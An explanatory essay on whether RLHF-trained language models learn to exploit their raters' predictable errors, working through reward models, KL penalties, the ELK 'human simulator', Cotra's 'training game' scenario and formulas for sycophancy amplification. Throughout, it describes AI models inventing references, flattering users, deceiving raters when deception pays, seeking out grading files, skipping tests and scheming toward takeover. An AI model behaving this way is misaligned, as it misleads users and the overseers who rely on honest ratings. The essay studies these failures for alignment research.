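# Can a language model predict its raters' biases, and will training for reward exploit them?

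## How ratings train a language model, and what is in dispute

Companies train chatbots in two broad stages. A neural network first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet, and then learns to give answers that people rate highly. The second stage usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) calls RLHF the central method for finetuning leading language models.

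Raters make mistakes, and some are regular enough to describe in a sentence. A language model trained on a large amount of human writing may be able to predict these regular mistakes before anyone has rated an answer. Some researchers expect the model to get part of its high ratings by exploiting them, while others expect its training on human text to prevent this.

### From text prediction to reward

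A language model that has only learned to predict text is called a *base model*. During training, it takes in a passage as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A base model given a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

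To get a model that reliably answers, developers sample answers from it and show them to *raters*, people who score the answers or pick the better of two. Some developers instead use another language model, an *AI rater*, which compares answers against written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version Constitutional AI.

Human judgements are slow and expensive, and the next step needs a great many scores. Developers therefore fit a *reward model*, a second network that learns from the raters' choices to predict how highly they would rate an answer they have never seen. With pairwise choices the usual recipe turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

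$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(A) - \hat r(B))}}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. An answer's truth affects the fit only if it influenced the raters' choices.

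Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training, now called the *policy*, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely this tends to wreck the writing, so developers commonly add a charge for drifting away from the model they started with. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, training tries to maximise

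$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over the answers the policy gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. For an answer that has become ten times as likely, this logarithm is about 2.3. A larger $\beta$ means more *optimisation pressure*, because reward then counts for more relative to the penalty. Many papers put their $\beta$ in front of the penalty instead, so a larger value there means less pressure. The objective has an exact solution, which determines how much a given advantage in reward raises an answer's probability.

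The penalty becomes very large when the policy favours text that the starting model gave almost no probability, and stays small when the policy does more of something the starting model already did fairly often. It contains no term for truth or harm. Developers have often already finetuned the starting model on example answers, so staying close to it can differ from staying close to internet text.

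A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-N*, in which the developer draws N answers from a model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the chosen answer is always one the model could produce without being trained on the reward. If a base model uses a particular trick once in a thousand answers, a batch of 16 will contain it about 1.6% of the time, and the developer will keep that answer if it gets the highest score.

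### Good, well rated, and predicted to be well rated

Suppose a user asks a language model whether a supplement improves sleep. The model could honestly answer that the evidence is thin and cite nothing, or it could confidently say yes and cite four journal articles that do not exist. Looking up four articles takes time, and Casper and colleagues point out that raters are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Raters who skip the check may rate the fabricated answer higher because its references make it look well researched.

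Each answer here has a quality $q$, an average rating $h$ and a predicted rating $\hat r$. (Putting quality on the same scale as ratings is a simplification, but a harmless one for this purpose.) The policy trains on $\hat r$ alone, and its distance from what anyone wanted splits into two parts:

$$\hat r - q = (h - q) + (\hat r - h)$$

The raters cause the gap between $h$ and $q$, and the reward model causes the gap between $\hat r$ and $h$. The reward model's errors can be bizarre. In one summarisation experiment, it came to reward the phrase "pls halp". More data and a larger reward model should shrink errors of this kind, but they don't correct the raters' errors. A perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' mistake more accurately than a poor one, favouring the invented references exactly as much as the raters do.

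Not every wrong rating matters equally. A rater may be tired, or click the wrong button, and such slips go in all directions. That is noise. *Rater bias* is a systematic, predictable gap between how people rate an answer and how good it is. If $b$ is the bias that raters share on some answer and $\varepsilon_i$ is the slip of rater $i$, then

$$\text{rating}_i = q + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Averaging over $n$ independent raters shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$. The bias $b$ is the same in every term of the average, so averaging does not change it.

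Suppose the honest answer deserves 6 out of 10 and gets 6 on average, while the fabricated one deserves 3 but gets 7. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 around those averages. A single rater who scores both will score the fabricated answer higher about 64% of the time, which leaves the honest answer a better than one-in-three chance. If the scores of a hundred raters are averaged, the fabricated answer comes out ahead more than 99.9% of the time.

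This depends on the raters erring in the same direction. If one rater loves bullet points and another hates them, such preferences cancel out across a large pool and only add noise to training. But Casper and colleagues note that mistakes can correlate across raters, for example when instructions to pick text that satisfies certain constraints lead them to prefer evasive answers. Failing to check references seems a likely case too, since every rater faces the same boredom and time pressure.

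Better raters, such as ones paid to open the references, would help where adding more raters does not. Casper and colleagues class simple mistakes from lack of time or attention as "tractable", meaning that developers could address them without giving up RLHF. They class the problem that answers can mislead people into approving of them as "fundamental", though they call the distinction a soft one. Invented references don't fit neatly into either class, because any one of them is easy to check but the incentive to produce things that only look checked remains.

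### The dispute

"AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues in item 20 that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that a system that learns faithfully from their feedback therefore learns a distorted description of what people want. He attributed the distortion to the ratings rather than to a flaw in the learner, because the best available explanation of the ratings includes the errors and so correctly predicts higher scores for the cases that fool people. He concluded that perfectly learning and maximising those ratings would be lethal.

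Some parts of this argument are more certain than others. A good predictor of ratings will, almost by definition, predict the mistaken ones too. The claim that the errors have short descriptions is empirical but plausible ("raters rarely check references" is four words). The lethal conclusion assumes that a model perfectly learns and perfectly maximizes the rewards raters assign, and no existing training run does either perfectly.

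Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) presents the wider disagreement as a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Simplicia points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is still slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased ratings would do more than lower performance a little.

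Her own proviso is most of the answer. The digit experiment works because the correct label is still the most frequent one, and a shared bias can change that. For the question about the supplement, the most common verdict is wrong, and more data only reinforces it. The digit result is reassuring about noise. It could also offer some comfort about bias if raters are biased on only a few questions and the network generalises from the rest, but the experiment does not test that.

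The argument about staying near internet text came up only in the comments below the play. Davis continued as Simplicia there, and a commenter took over Doomimir's part, noting that they did not share all of the character's views. Simplicia argues that a language model's abilities seem to come mostly from predicting text. In her view, RLHF is a light adjustment afterwards, and the KL penalty keeps it from pulling the policy too far from a "known-safe baseline". A policy that began to threaten or bribe its raters would be far from that baseline. She does expect some *sycophancy*, meaning telling people what they want to hear, especially by agreeing with a false belief they have expressed. She considers it a real problem but a much less frightening one.

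The commenter replied that the same facts support the opposite conclusion. Offering a rater $100 to call something an apple is a simple idea, the commenter argued, and would be simple for a model trained on so much human writing. Nothing about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict internet text, favours models that leave predictable errors alone, and "all that pretraining will make it easier for the model to exploit raters". As for the penalty, nobody in the exchange had derived any safety property from a bound on KL divergence. The commenter also reported hearing from people who work with RLHF that larger models exploit rater mistakes more. This was hearsay, so Davis reasonably asked for the details.

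Neither side's argument is fully convincing. Calling the base model a "known-safe baseline" assumes a good deal, because internet text contains flattery, bluffing and fake expertise, and a base model can produce all of it. Invented references seem likely to incur an especially small KL penalty, since they have the same form as millions of real ones. On the other side, a model may easily understand a trick without training ever rewarding it for using the trick. Simplicia reports that GPT-4, asked how one might get good ratings, put "Offering Incentives for Mislabeling" seventh on a list of eight. She takes this as a sign that such reasoning appears on the internet, and she is right that describing a bribe is different from trying to maximise reward.

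The absence of bribes in practice also does little to settle the dispute. According to the commenter, bribes would not work because raters know the model cannot pay. The commenter used threats and bribes as stand-ins for less obvious methods that do work on people, and listed unchecked citations as one hypothetical case.

### Two routes to the same bad answer

The commenter's main example was a robot hand. In 2017, researchers whom Davis identifies as Amodei and colleagues used human feedback to train the hand to grasp a ball in a three-dimensional scene. The raters saw only flat images of the scene. According to Casper and colleagues, the hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the ball instead of towards the ball, and the raters could not tell the difference. From the camera's angle, the hand appeared to be holding the ball.

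This is an example of *exploiting a rater*, which here means earning a higher rating through a rater bias instead of a better answer, with or without intent. The commenter offered it as an early case of a model learning to predict raters' errors. Davis replied that the hand was trained from scratch with pure reinforcement learning, and its policy had never read anything about people or cameras. The algorithm tried movements, some happened to put the hand in front of the ball, the reward model scored those well because raters had, and training made them more frequent. If any part of the system had learned the raters' bias, it was the reward model.

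That route is *selection*. A sampled answer happens to exploit a rater's bias and training reinforces the habit, so the policy needs no model of the rater. The alternative is *rater modelling*, in which the policy represents what the rater will reward and chooses its answer accordingly. In the play, Doomimir means something like this when he warns of ["playing the training game"](#).

A language model could come to invent references through selection or by modeling its raters. Under selection, a base model occasionally invents a reference because references are common in the kind of text it imitates. Raters like the result, and training reinforces the habit until the policy does it constantly, even for readers who will check. A policy that models its raters would cite real articles or none when told that an expert will check every source, and would invent references only for readers unlikely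 to check. That pattern is only suggestive, because selection can also produce it if the training data happened to include both kinds of rater. Testing the policy with a kind of rater absent from training would better distinguish the two explanations.

Pretraining could contribute to both selection and rater modelling. Selection depends on which habits the base model already shows often enough for training to find them. Rater modelling depends on how well the model can predict a particular person's judgement, and on whether training leads it to use that prediction. The robot hand fooled its raters without any pretraining, so exploiting raters does not prove that a policy models them.

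## The argument that a text predictor will model its raters

The robot hand found its raters' blind spot by trial and error. A language model starts reward training with much more information about people, and several writers have argued that this makes exploitation likely. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Predicting text well means predicting the people who write it, including what they praise and what they wrongly believe.
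2. Raters resemble those people.
3. A short, regular error costs little to learn once a model has the concepts involved.
4. Where a high rating and a good answer come apart, training favours the high rating.
5. Training therefore tends to produce a policy that exploits its raters.

Critics mostly accept that predicting text teaches a model a lot about people. They object more to the conclusion, because a model can have knowledge that training never leads it to use.

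### What predicting text teaches about people

Training a base model only lowers its *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that came next. The model is never instructed to study people, but a lot of text is hard to predict without some idea of who wrote it. When someone on a forum asks whether a supplement helps with sleep, the next reply is more likely to come from an enthusiast than from a pharmacologist. A model that always predicted the pharmacologist's answer would therefore do badly. It would also do badly if it expected every misleading post to draw corrections, because readers often thank the person who misled them.

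In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra argues that predicting many genres of text with high accuracy pushes a model beyond surface patterns towards general principles, including "intuitive psychology". Crude statistics are enough to be fairly good at many kinds of text, and memorisation is enough for a very narrow kind, such as the wedding announcements in one newspaper, but neither gives high accuracy on many genres at once.

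Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, proposed a similar rule of thumb in 2023: if an ability would lower the training loss and current models lack it, it will probably appear later. He allowed for exceptions, since the loss could stop falling or other abilities could lower it instead. The rule doesn't establish how accurately a given model predicts people's judgements, so that has to be measured.

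It is plausible, but less certain, that raters resemble the people who write online. They have mostly heard the same myths and are impressed by the same confident tone. But unlike ordinary writers, they compare two answers against a page of instructions, often quickly and for a fixed payment. Skimming an answer and clicking on it produces no text, so a base model has to infer that habit from what people write about skimming. An AI rater may be easier to predict, since it was probably trained on much the same text as the policy.

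A model can often exploit a bias its raters share without knowing them individually. Steinhardt pointed out that in a short exchange a model can use only strategies that work on an average person, while a long one lets it infer someone's politics, background and fears. The commenter who played Doomimir in the exchange with Davis gave the example of a falsehood that most people believe. A language model may have read the experts who refute it, but the raters haven't, and neither have the developers, who don't employ experts in most subjects, so the raters reward the false answer without anyone involved noticing.

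### The human simulator and the direct translator

In that example the model has information about both the truth and what people believe, and training on ratings could teach it to report either one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined these two possibilities in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

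Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious way to train it is on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

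Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree on the training cases as long as people label them all correctly. But when a theft would fool everybody, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

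A single labelling mistake makes the human simulator fit the labels better than the direct translator, because only the human simulator reproduces it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside to show that the problem arises even with perfect labels. For RLHF, though, the mistakes are the main issue. A policy that works like the direct translator would say that the evidence for the supplement is weak, while one that works like the human simulator would produce whatever a hurried rater would take for a well-researched answer.

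Better labels help up to a point. One proposal is to have a person plan the tampering and then label the result, since that person knows what happened even if an observer would miss it. A reporter that simulates the observer would then score worse. But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful person who checks for every trick a human planner could have thought of. It would pass this test and still miss a trick that no human understands. Similarly, paying raters to open a chatbot's references would stop it from gaining reward by inventing them, but the chatbot could still exploit errors that even careful raters make.

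Other attempts to favour the direct translator have had similar problems. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope that a reporter responding to the real situation would have more to report. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the footage. Its answers then vary a great deal without being more honest.

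Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could describe one consistent way for it to fail, however unlikely. They showed that ordinary training on human labels doesn't rule out the human simulator, but they didn't predict how often real training would produce one. That depends partly on whether the simulator is easier to learn than the alternative.

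### How much an error costs to learn

The direct translator at first seems simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only a way to look up information the predictor already contains, while the simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons. If so, a training method that penalises complexity would favour honesty.

Translating takes more resources as the predictor's model of the world grows, while simulating a person does not. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only larger objects that move, flicker or collide. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The set of rules people use to predict the objects grows more slowly. If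 the objects are large enough, imitating the people takes less storage than translating for them.

Penalising computation time looks more promising. The human simulator must reproduce a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy to reason through. Christiano and colleagues thought a clever choice of questions might preserve it, but they left the matter open.

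Pretraining changes the comparison because a pretrained language model normally already has much of the human model it would need. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could reuse the predictor's existing model of human behaviour, and that this seems "almost inevitable" if developers train the two together. Their argument didn't depend on this, because they thought training could favour the human simulator even if it had to model people from scratch.

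A rough calculation shows how few comparisons a model might need to learn a particular rater error. Suppose a pretrained model already has the concepts for a thousand simple rules of the form "raters like answers that contain X". Picking one rule out of a thousand takes about 10 bits of information. In the supplement example, a single rater scores the fabricated answer higher about 64% of the time. Each comparison therefore gives, on average, about 0.057 bits of evidence that raters favour invented references rather than choose at random. An ideal learner would need about 175 comparisons to identify the rule.

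A real network learns less efficiently than an ideal learner. The fabricated answer is also the more confident one, so the network would need varied comparisons to learn which feature the raters like. Still, a network with no pretraining would first have to learn what a reference is, which would take far more than a few hundred comparisons.

The reward model, rather than the policy, may be the network that learns the raters' errors. Developers commonly build it from a pretrained language model too, so it starts with the same ability to predict which answers will fool people. Once it scores those answers highly, selecting for high scores can exploit the raters' errors even if the policy has learned nothing about raters.

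An optimist can fairly reply that human text also teaches what good answers look like. The internet is full of explanations, corrections and careful arguments, so the ingredients of honesty are no harder to learn than those of deceit. Steinhardt thought they might even be easier, because training text contains plenty about politeness and truth and some mild deception such as flattery, but comparatively little about how to deceive someone outright, for example by working out which sources they will check. A model with few ratings to learn from would rely on its pretraining and tend towards truth or mild deception. With more ratings, it could learn where its raters' blind spots are.

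A reward model that can identify the better answer can still predict raters more accurately by learning their regular errors. Suppose that in 50,000 comparisons, raters pick the wrong answer 1,000 times because they didn't open the references. A reward model that always prefers the better answer mispredicts those 1,000 choices, and one extra rule about references would correct nearly all of them. If the 1,000 mistakes were slips of the mouse, no rule would predict them, and the reward model would have to memorise them one by one.

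### When deception pays

That training favours a higher rating over a better answer is close to true by definition, since the rating is what it has to work with. A policy doesn't collect the higher rating every time, however, because raters sometimes notice. Steinhardt worked out what this implies with a simple example. Ratings run from 1 to 7. A typical good answer earns 6, a deceptive answer earns 6.5 if the rater misses the deception, and it earns 1 if the rater catches it. If $p$ is the chance that the deception succeeds, deceiving pays only when

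$$6.5\,p + 1\,(1-p) > 6, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

A model that can fool its raters 90% of the time would average 5.95 by deceiving them, slightly less than it would by being honest. At 92% it would average 6.06, slightly more. The model could therefore get better at deception for a long time while remaining honest, until a small further improvement made deception the better strategy. A developer who tested it just below that threshold would find it honest, but the test wouldn't show that it was unable to deceive.

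Steinhardt expected a smoother change in practice, because the chance of success varies from question to question. Suppose it is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Deception is then worthwhile on about 18% of questions. If the model improves until the range is 80% to 100%, deception is worthwhile on about 45% of them. This increase is gradual, but still faster than the improvement in the average success rate, which rises only from 75% to 90%.

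Two features of training should make the onset even more gradual. An advantage of 0.06 points should barely change a policy under a KL penalty. Training also reinforces only what the policy tries. If raters have punished clumsy lies for months, the policy may lie so rarely that it could pass the threshold without training reinforcing its lies. This delay is only partly reassuring, because a policy that models its raters could recognise a safe opportunity to lie without having to find it by chance.

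The 91% also depends heavily on the numbers. If a good honest answer earns $g$, an uncaught deception $u$ and a caught one $c$, with $c$ the lowest and $u$ the highest, then deception pays when

$$p > \frac{g-c}{u-c}$$

On a hard question where an honest "I don't know" earns only 4, the threshold falls to about 55%. Flattery is even less risky, since a rater who notices it may take off only half a point. If the plain answer scores 6, successful flattery 6.5 and failed flattery 5.5, flattery raises the expected score whenever it works more than half the time. By this reasoning, flattery should appear early (base models already show some sycophancy), followed by bluffing on questions where honest answers score badly. Outright deception on easy questions should appear last, if at all.

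### From reward to motive

Cotra took the argument furthest, in an essay about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model named Alex to do scientific research. Alex learns first to predict text and video, then to imitate people at a computer, and finally to earn reward on a wide range of tasks, with much of the reward based on human judgements. By the end, Alex has a very accurate model of its situation, which Cotra compares to an English student's knowledge of exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks.

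People's judgement has systematic errors, so deceit will sometimes earn Alex more reward than honesty. Alex is a skilled enough planner to recognise this, and Cotra expects it to deceive people in those cases because training pushes it towards higher reward. She calls this "playing the training game", which means looking safe and helpful at all times while manipulating people wherever that scores better. When Magma's staff catch a lie, they penalise it, which trains Alex to stop telling the lies they can catch.

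Cotra thought the story would more likely than not end in an AI takeover if the company races ahead, this kind of training is enough to produce extremely capable systems, and the company takes only basic and obvious precautions. She called the exact scenario very unlikely, and she adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to make the argument clear, without claiming they were true. Her account of how Alex comes to deceive its raters requires a policy that understands what will be rewarded and chooses its answers on that basis, but it doesn't require a takeover.

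The best-known objection is the title of an essay by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, "Reward is not the optimization target". *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) restates its central point more plainly. Reward is a number in the rule that updates the model's parameters, not a treat that the model receives and learns to want. The update makes whatever produced a high-scoring answer more likely to happen again. A policy trained this way can acquire many habits that scored well in training without learning to pursue high scores.

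Davis, writing as Simplicia, made the same point using the example of heroin. Many people avoid it because taking it would give them a strong urge to take more. Rewards can shape an agent without the agent pursuing every available reward. A policy that has formed honest habits might therefore leave a loophole alone, because it rarely does anything that would lead training to reinforce exploiting it.

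This is a serious problem for the claim that training must produce something like Alex. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that training produces exploitation, because selection can make invented references common whether or not the policy wants anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a parallel case from programming, where a model could learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about how anyone scores its work. Either kind of policy would fool the rater, but the problem spreads further if the policy models its raters, because it can then find new weaknesses in people it did not encounter in training, while a habit stays close to the situations that formed it.

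A policy might also be driven by something other than habit or a desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines the classic reward-seeker as a system that wants high reward on its current task, and argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible. Showing that a policy doesn't care about reward itself would therefore not show that its motives are harmless.

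Davis also objected that current systems are "reasoning with" rather than "reasoning about". When GPT-4 listed ways to get good ratings, it was "reasoning with", since it was reproducing on request a kind of reasoning found in human writing. Trying to maximise its own reward would be "reasoning about". The distinction is sound, and it means that asking a model about raters' weaknesses can't show that it exploits them.

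But it describes the model at one moment, and training keeps changing the model. If answers that use knowledge of the rater score higher, and the model produces a few of them by chance, training will strengthen whatever connects that knowledge to the answer. Researchers could test this by changing what a model knows about its raters and seeing whether its behaviour changes. It also helps to have a weaker model supply the labels, as in weak-to-strong experiments, so that the researchers know the right answer when the labels are wrong.

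### Models that have read about their own training

If Turner is right that reward doesn't turn into a goal, it isn't obvious why a policy would start thinking about its raters. According to an argument from 2026, the explanation is pretraining. The argument is named after *demand characteristics*, the psychological term for cues in an experiment that let participants guess its purpose and change their behaviour to fit, often without meaning to. The psychologist Martin Orne did pioneering work on them. A volunteer who has read the experimenter's earlier papers may produce exactly the expected result and ruin the study.

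Language models' training text describes RLHF, reward models and the tests that developers use to check a model's behaviour. It also includes published lists of raters' mistakes, such as the one by Casper and colleagues. A model in training can therefore recognise roughly what situation it is in and reason about what the scoring probably rewards. At this point it has no particular goal of scoring well, but if the scoring is imperfect, answers based on this reasoning will sometimes score higher than answers from a model that just did the task, and training will reinforce the reasoning along with the answers.

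This version needs weaker assumptions than Cotra's, because the model doesn't have to be a skilled planner or want reward. It is also consistent with Turner's view that reward shapes a model from outside. The resemblance between raters and internet writers also matters less, because the model has read about raters specifically. The argument does require the scoring to differ from what the developers wanted, because with perfect scoring, guessing the rule and doing the task would lead to the same answer.

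Its main evidence comes from an experimental model that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied with OpenAI. The researchers compared versions of the model from before and after a period of reinforcement learning aimed only at making it more capable. The earlier version reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 2.0% of its runs and the later version in 20.6%. In its written reasoning, the later version speculated about what "the scoring may reward", tried to recall similar tests, and in one environment looked for the file that graded it.

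The increase is large, and nobody had trained the model to think about evaluation. But it is weaker evidence about human raters, because the training rewarded success at tasks and the figures count reasoning about evaluation, not answers that fooled a person. The figures also cover only the reasoning the model wrote down. Showing that training favours this reasoning in particular would require checking that it grew more than the model's reasoning in general. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in behaviour during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. Later versions followed beliefs about the grader more closely than earlier ones did.

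Apollo Research and OpenAI had interpreted their results as possible *scheming*, in which a model hides goals of its own and behaves well in training to protect them. A schemer would keep pursuing its goals in a setting with no sign of a test, whereas a model that merely responds to cues should think about graders less there, and also less if someone convinces it that no one is scoring its answers. The experimental model's runs all took place in settings that looked like evaluations, so they can't show which explanation is right.

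If the demand-characteristics account is right, the obvious remedies have drawbacks. Developers could remove descriptions of RLHF and safety testing from the training text, but that would also remove useful knowledge. They could penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions the grader, but the model could still take the grader into account without writing about it.

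## What the mathematics of staying near a base model implies

In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia based her reassurance on the KL penalty. The exact solution of the training objective shows how strongly that penalty limits any exploit whose frequency in the starting model is known.

### The exact solution

Take a single prompt and let the policy be any probability distribution over answers. The standard derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in a few lines, attaches a multiplier $\lambda$ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and differentiates the objective (reward minus the KL penalty) with respect to the probability of one answer. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

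$$\hat r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\ln \pi(y) = \ln \pi_0(y) + \beta\,\hat r(y)$ plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta \hat r(y)}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward. Only differences in reward matter, since adding a point to every score changes $Z$ and nothing else. An answer that had a probability of exactly zero stays at zero however well it scores.

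Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. They wanted to explain why RLHF needs the penalty. Without it, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward is perfect. Researchers had already seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where models trained for reward became repetitive and less fluent. With the penalty, the best policy keeps much of the starting model's variety.

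In the Bayesian reading, the update treats a high predicted rating as evidence in an answer's favour. If raters like invented references, the update favours answers that contain them, and a good prior only limits the shift towards those answers. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the target. Rater bias makes the target wrong, so a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to the wrong target.

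### Common exploits and rare ones

Return to the question about the sleep supplement, and sort the possible answers into those that invent references and those that don't. To keep the arithmetic simple, give every answer in a class the same reward, with the inventing class ahead by $\Delta$. If the starting model invents references with probability $p$, the trained policy does so with probability $p'$, where

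$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\beta\Delta}$$

If the starting model invents references in 5% of answers and $\beta\Delta$ is 3, then $e^{\beta\Delta}$ is about 20 and the policy invents references 51% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.87 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). If raters pick the fabricated answer 64% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices learns a score gap $\Delta$ of a little under 0.6, so $\beta\Delta = 3$ corresponds to a $\beta$ slightly above 5.

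Now suppose the exploit is something people almost never write, with a base probability of one in a million. The same reward advantage raises it only to about 0.00002, or one answer in 50,000. Forcing it up to 51% would cost about 6.4 nats. The calculation for four starting points looks like this:

| Base probability of the exploit | Probability after training at βΔ = 3 | KL cost of raising it to 0.51 | βΔ needed to reach 0.51 |
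|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.24 nats | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.87 nats | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 2.9 nats | 7.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 6.4 nats | 13.9 |

The penalty therefore restrains exploits that are rare in human text but barely restrains common ones, such as flattery and bluffing. Both sides of the comment thread were partly right. Simplicia expected the penalty to suppress threats and bribes aimed at raters, and at moderate pressure it will, if the base model almost never produces them in answer to an ordinary question.

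Even the protection against rare exploits is weaker than the third column suggests, because the pressure required to bring an exploit to a given frequency grows with the logarithm of its rarity. An exploit with a base probability of one in a million is 50,000 times rarer than one at 5%, but needs only 4.6 times as much pressure to reach the same frequency. If raters liked the rare exploit as much as they like invented references, raising $\beta$ from about 5 to about 24 would bring it to half of all answers.

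The same formula applies to good answers. If careful, honest answers make up 5% of the starting model's output and score higher by the same margin, their share also rises to 51%, at a KL divergence of 0.87 nats from the starting model. A stronger penalty limits both the improvement and the exploit.

### From biased comparisons to changed behaviour

Real answers vary in reward within each class. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case, using agreement with a user's false belief as the exploit. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their first theorem follows directly from the exact solution:

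$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\; e^{\beta \hat r}\big)$$

Training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward are positively correlated among the starting model's answers. We can estimate all the quantities on the right from samples of the starting model, before any reinforcement learning.

Because $g$ takes only two values, the covariance splits into simpler parts. Write $p$ for the starting model's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{\beta\hat r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The change in the rate of agreement is then

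$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In the example with a 5% base rate, $m_1$ is 20 times $m_0$, and the formula gives a rise of 46 percentage points, as before.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the starting model gives the two kinds of answer equally often, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost nothing to amplify in a model that is confident in its knowledge whatever the user believes. That is right when $\beta$ is moderate. But if agreement scores higher, $m_1$ grows exponentially with $\beta$, so a large enough $\beta$ can outweigh a small $p(1-p)$, as the last row of the table shows.

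When pressure is weak, $e^{\beta\hat r}$ is roughly $1 + \beta\hat r$, and the change in agreement is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the *mean reward gap*. This gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If it is positive, training at first makes the model more sycophantic.

The effect of strong pressure depends more on the few answers with exceptional scores. Shapira and colleagues give a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1 and correcting answers score 0, apart from a rare few that score much higher. If 1% of the corrections score 5, the corrections average only 0.05, and weak pressure favours agreement. Once $\beta$ passes about 1.04, the high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement falls below its starting rate. A few flattering answers with very high scores can likewise make strong pressure favour flattery where weak pressure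 favoured honesty. A developer therefore can't safely extrapolate from a light training run to a heavy one.

The reward gap comes only from how raters judge *mixed pairs*, which each contain an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The log-odds for a pair are the logarithm of the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer divided by the chance that the rater prefers the correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the raters' choices fit the usual formula for turning score differences into probabilities, an ideal reward model's mean gap equals the average of these log-odds. When the choices don't fit the formula, a large enough average still guarantees a positive gap.

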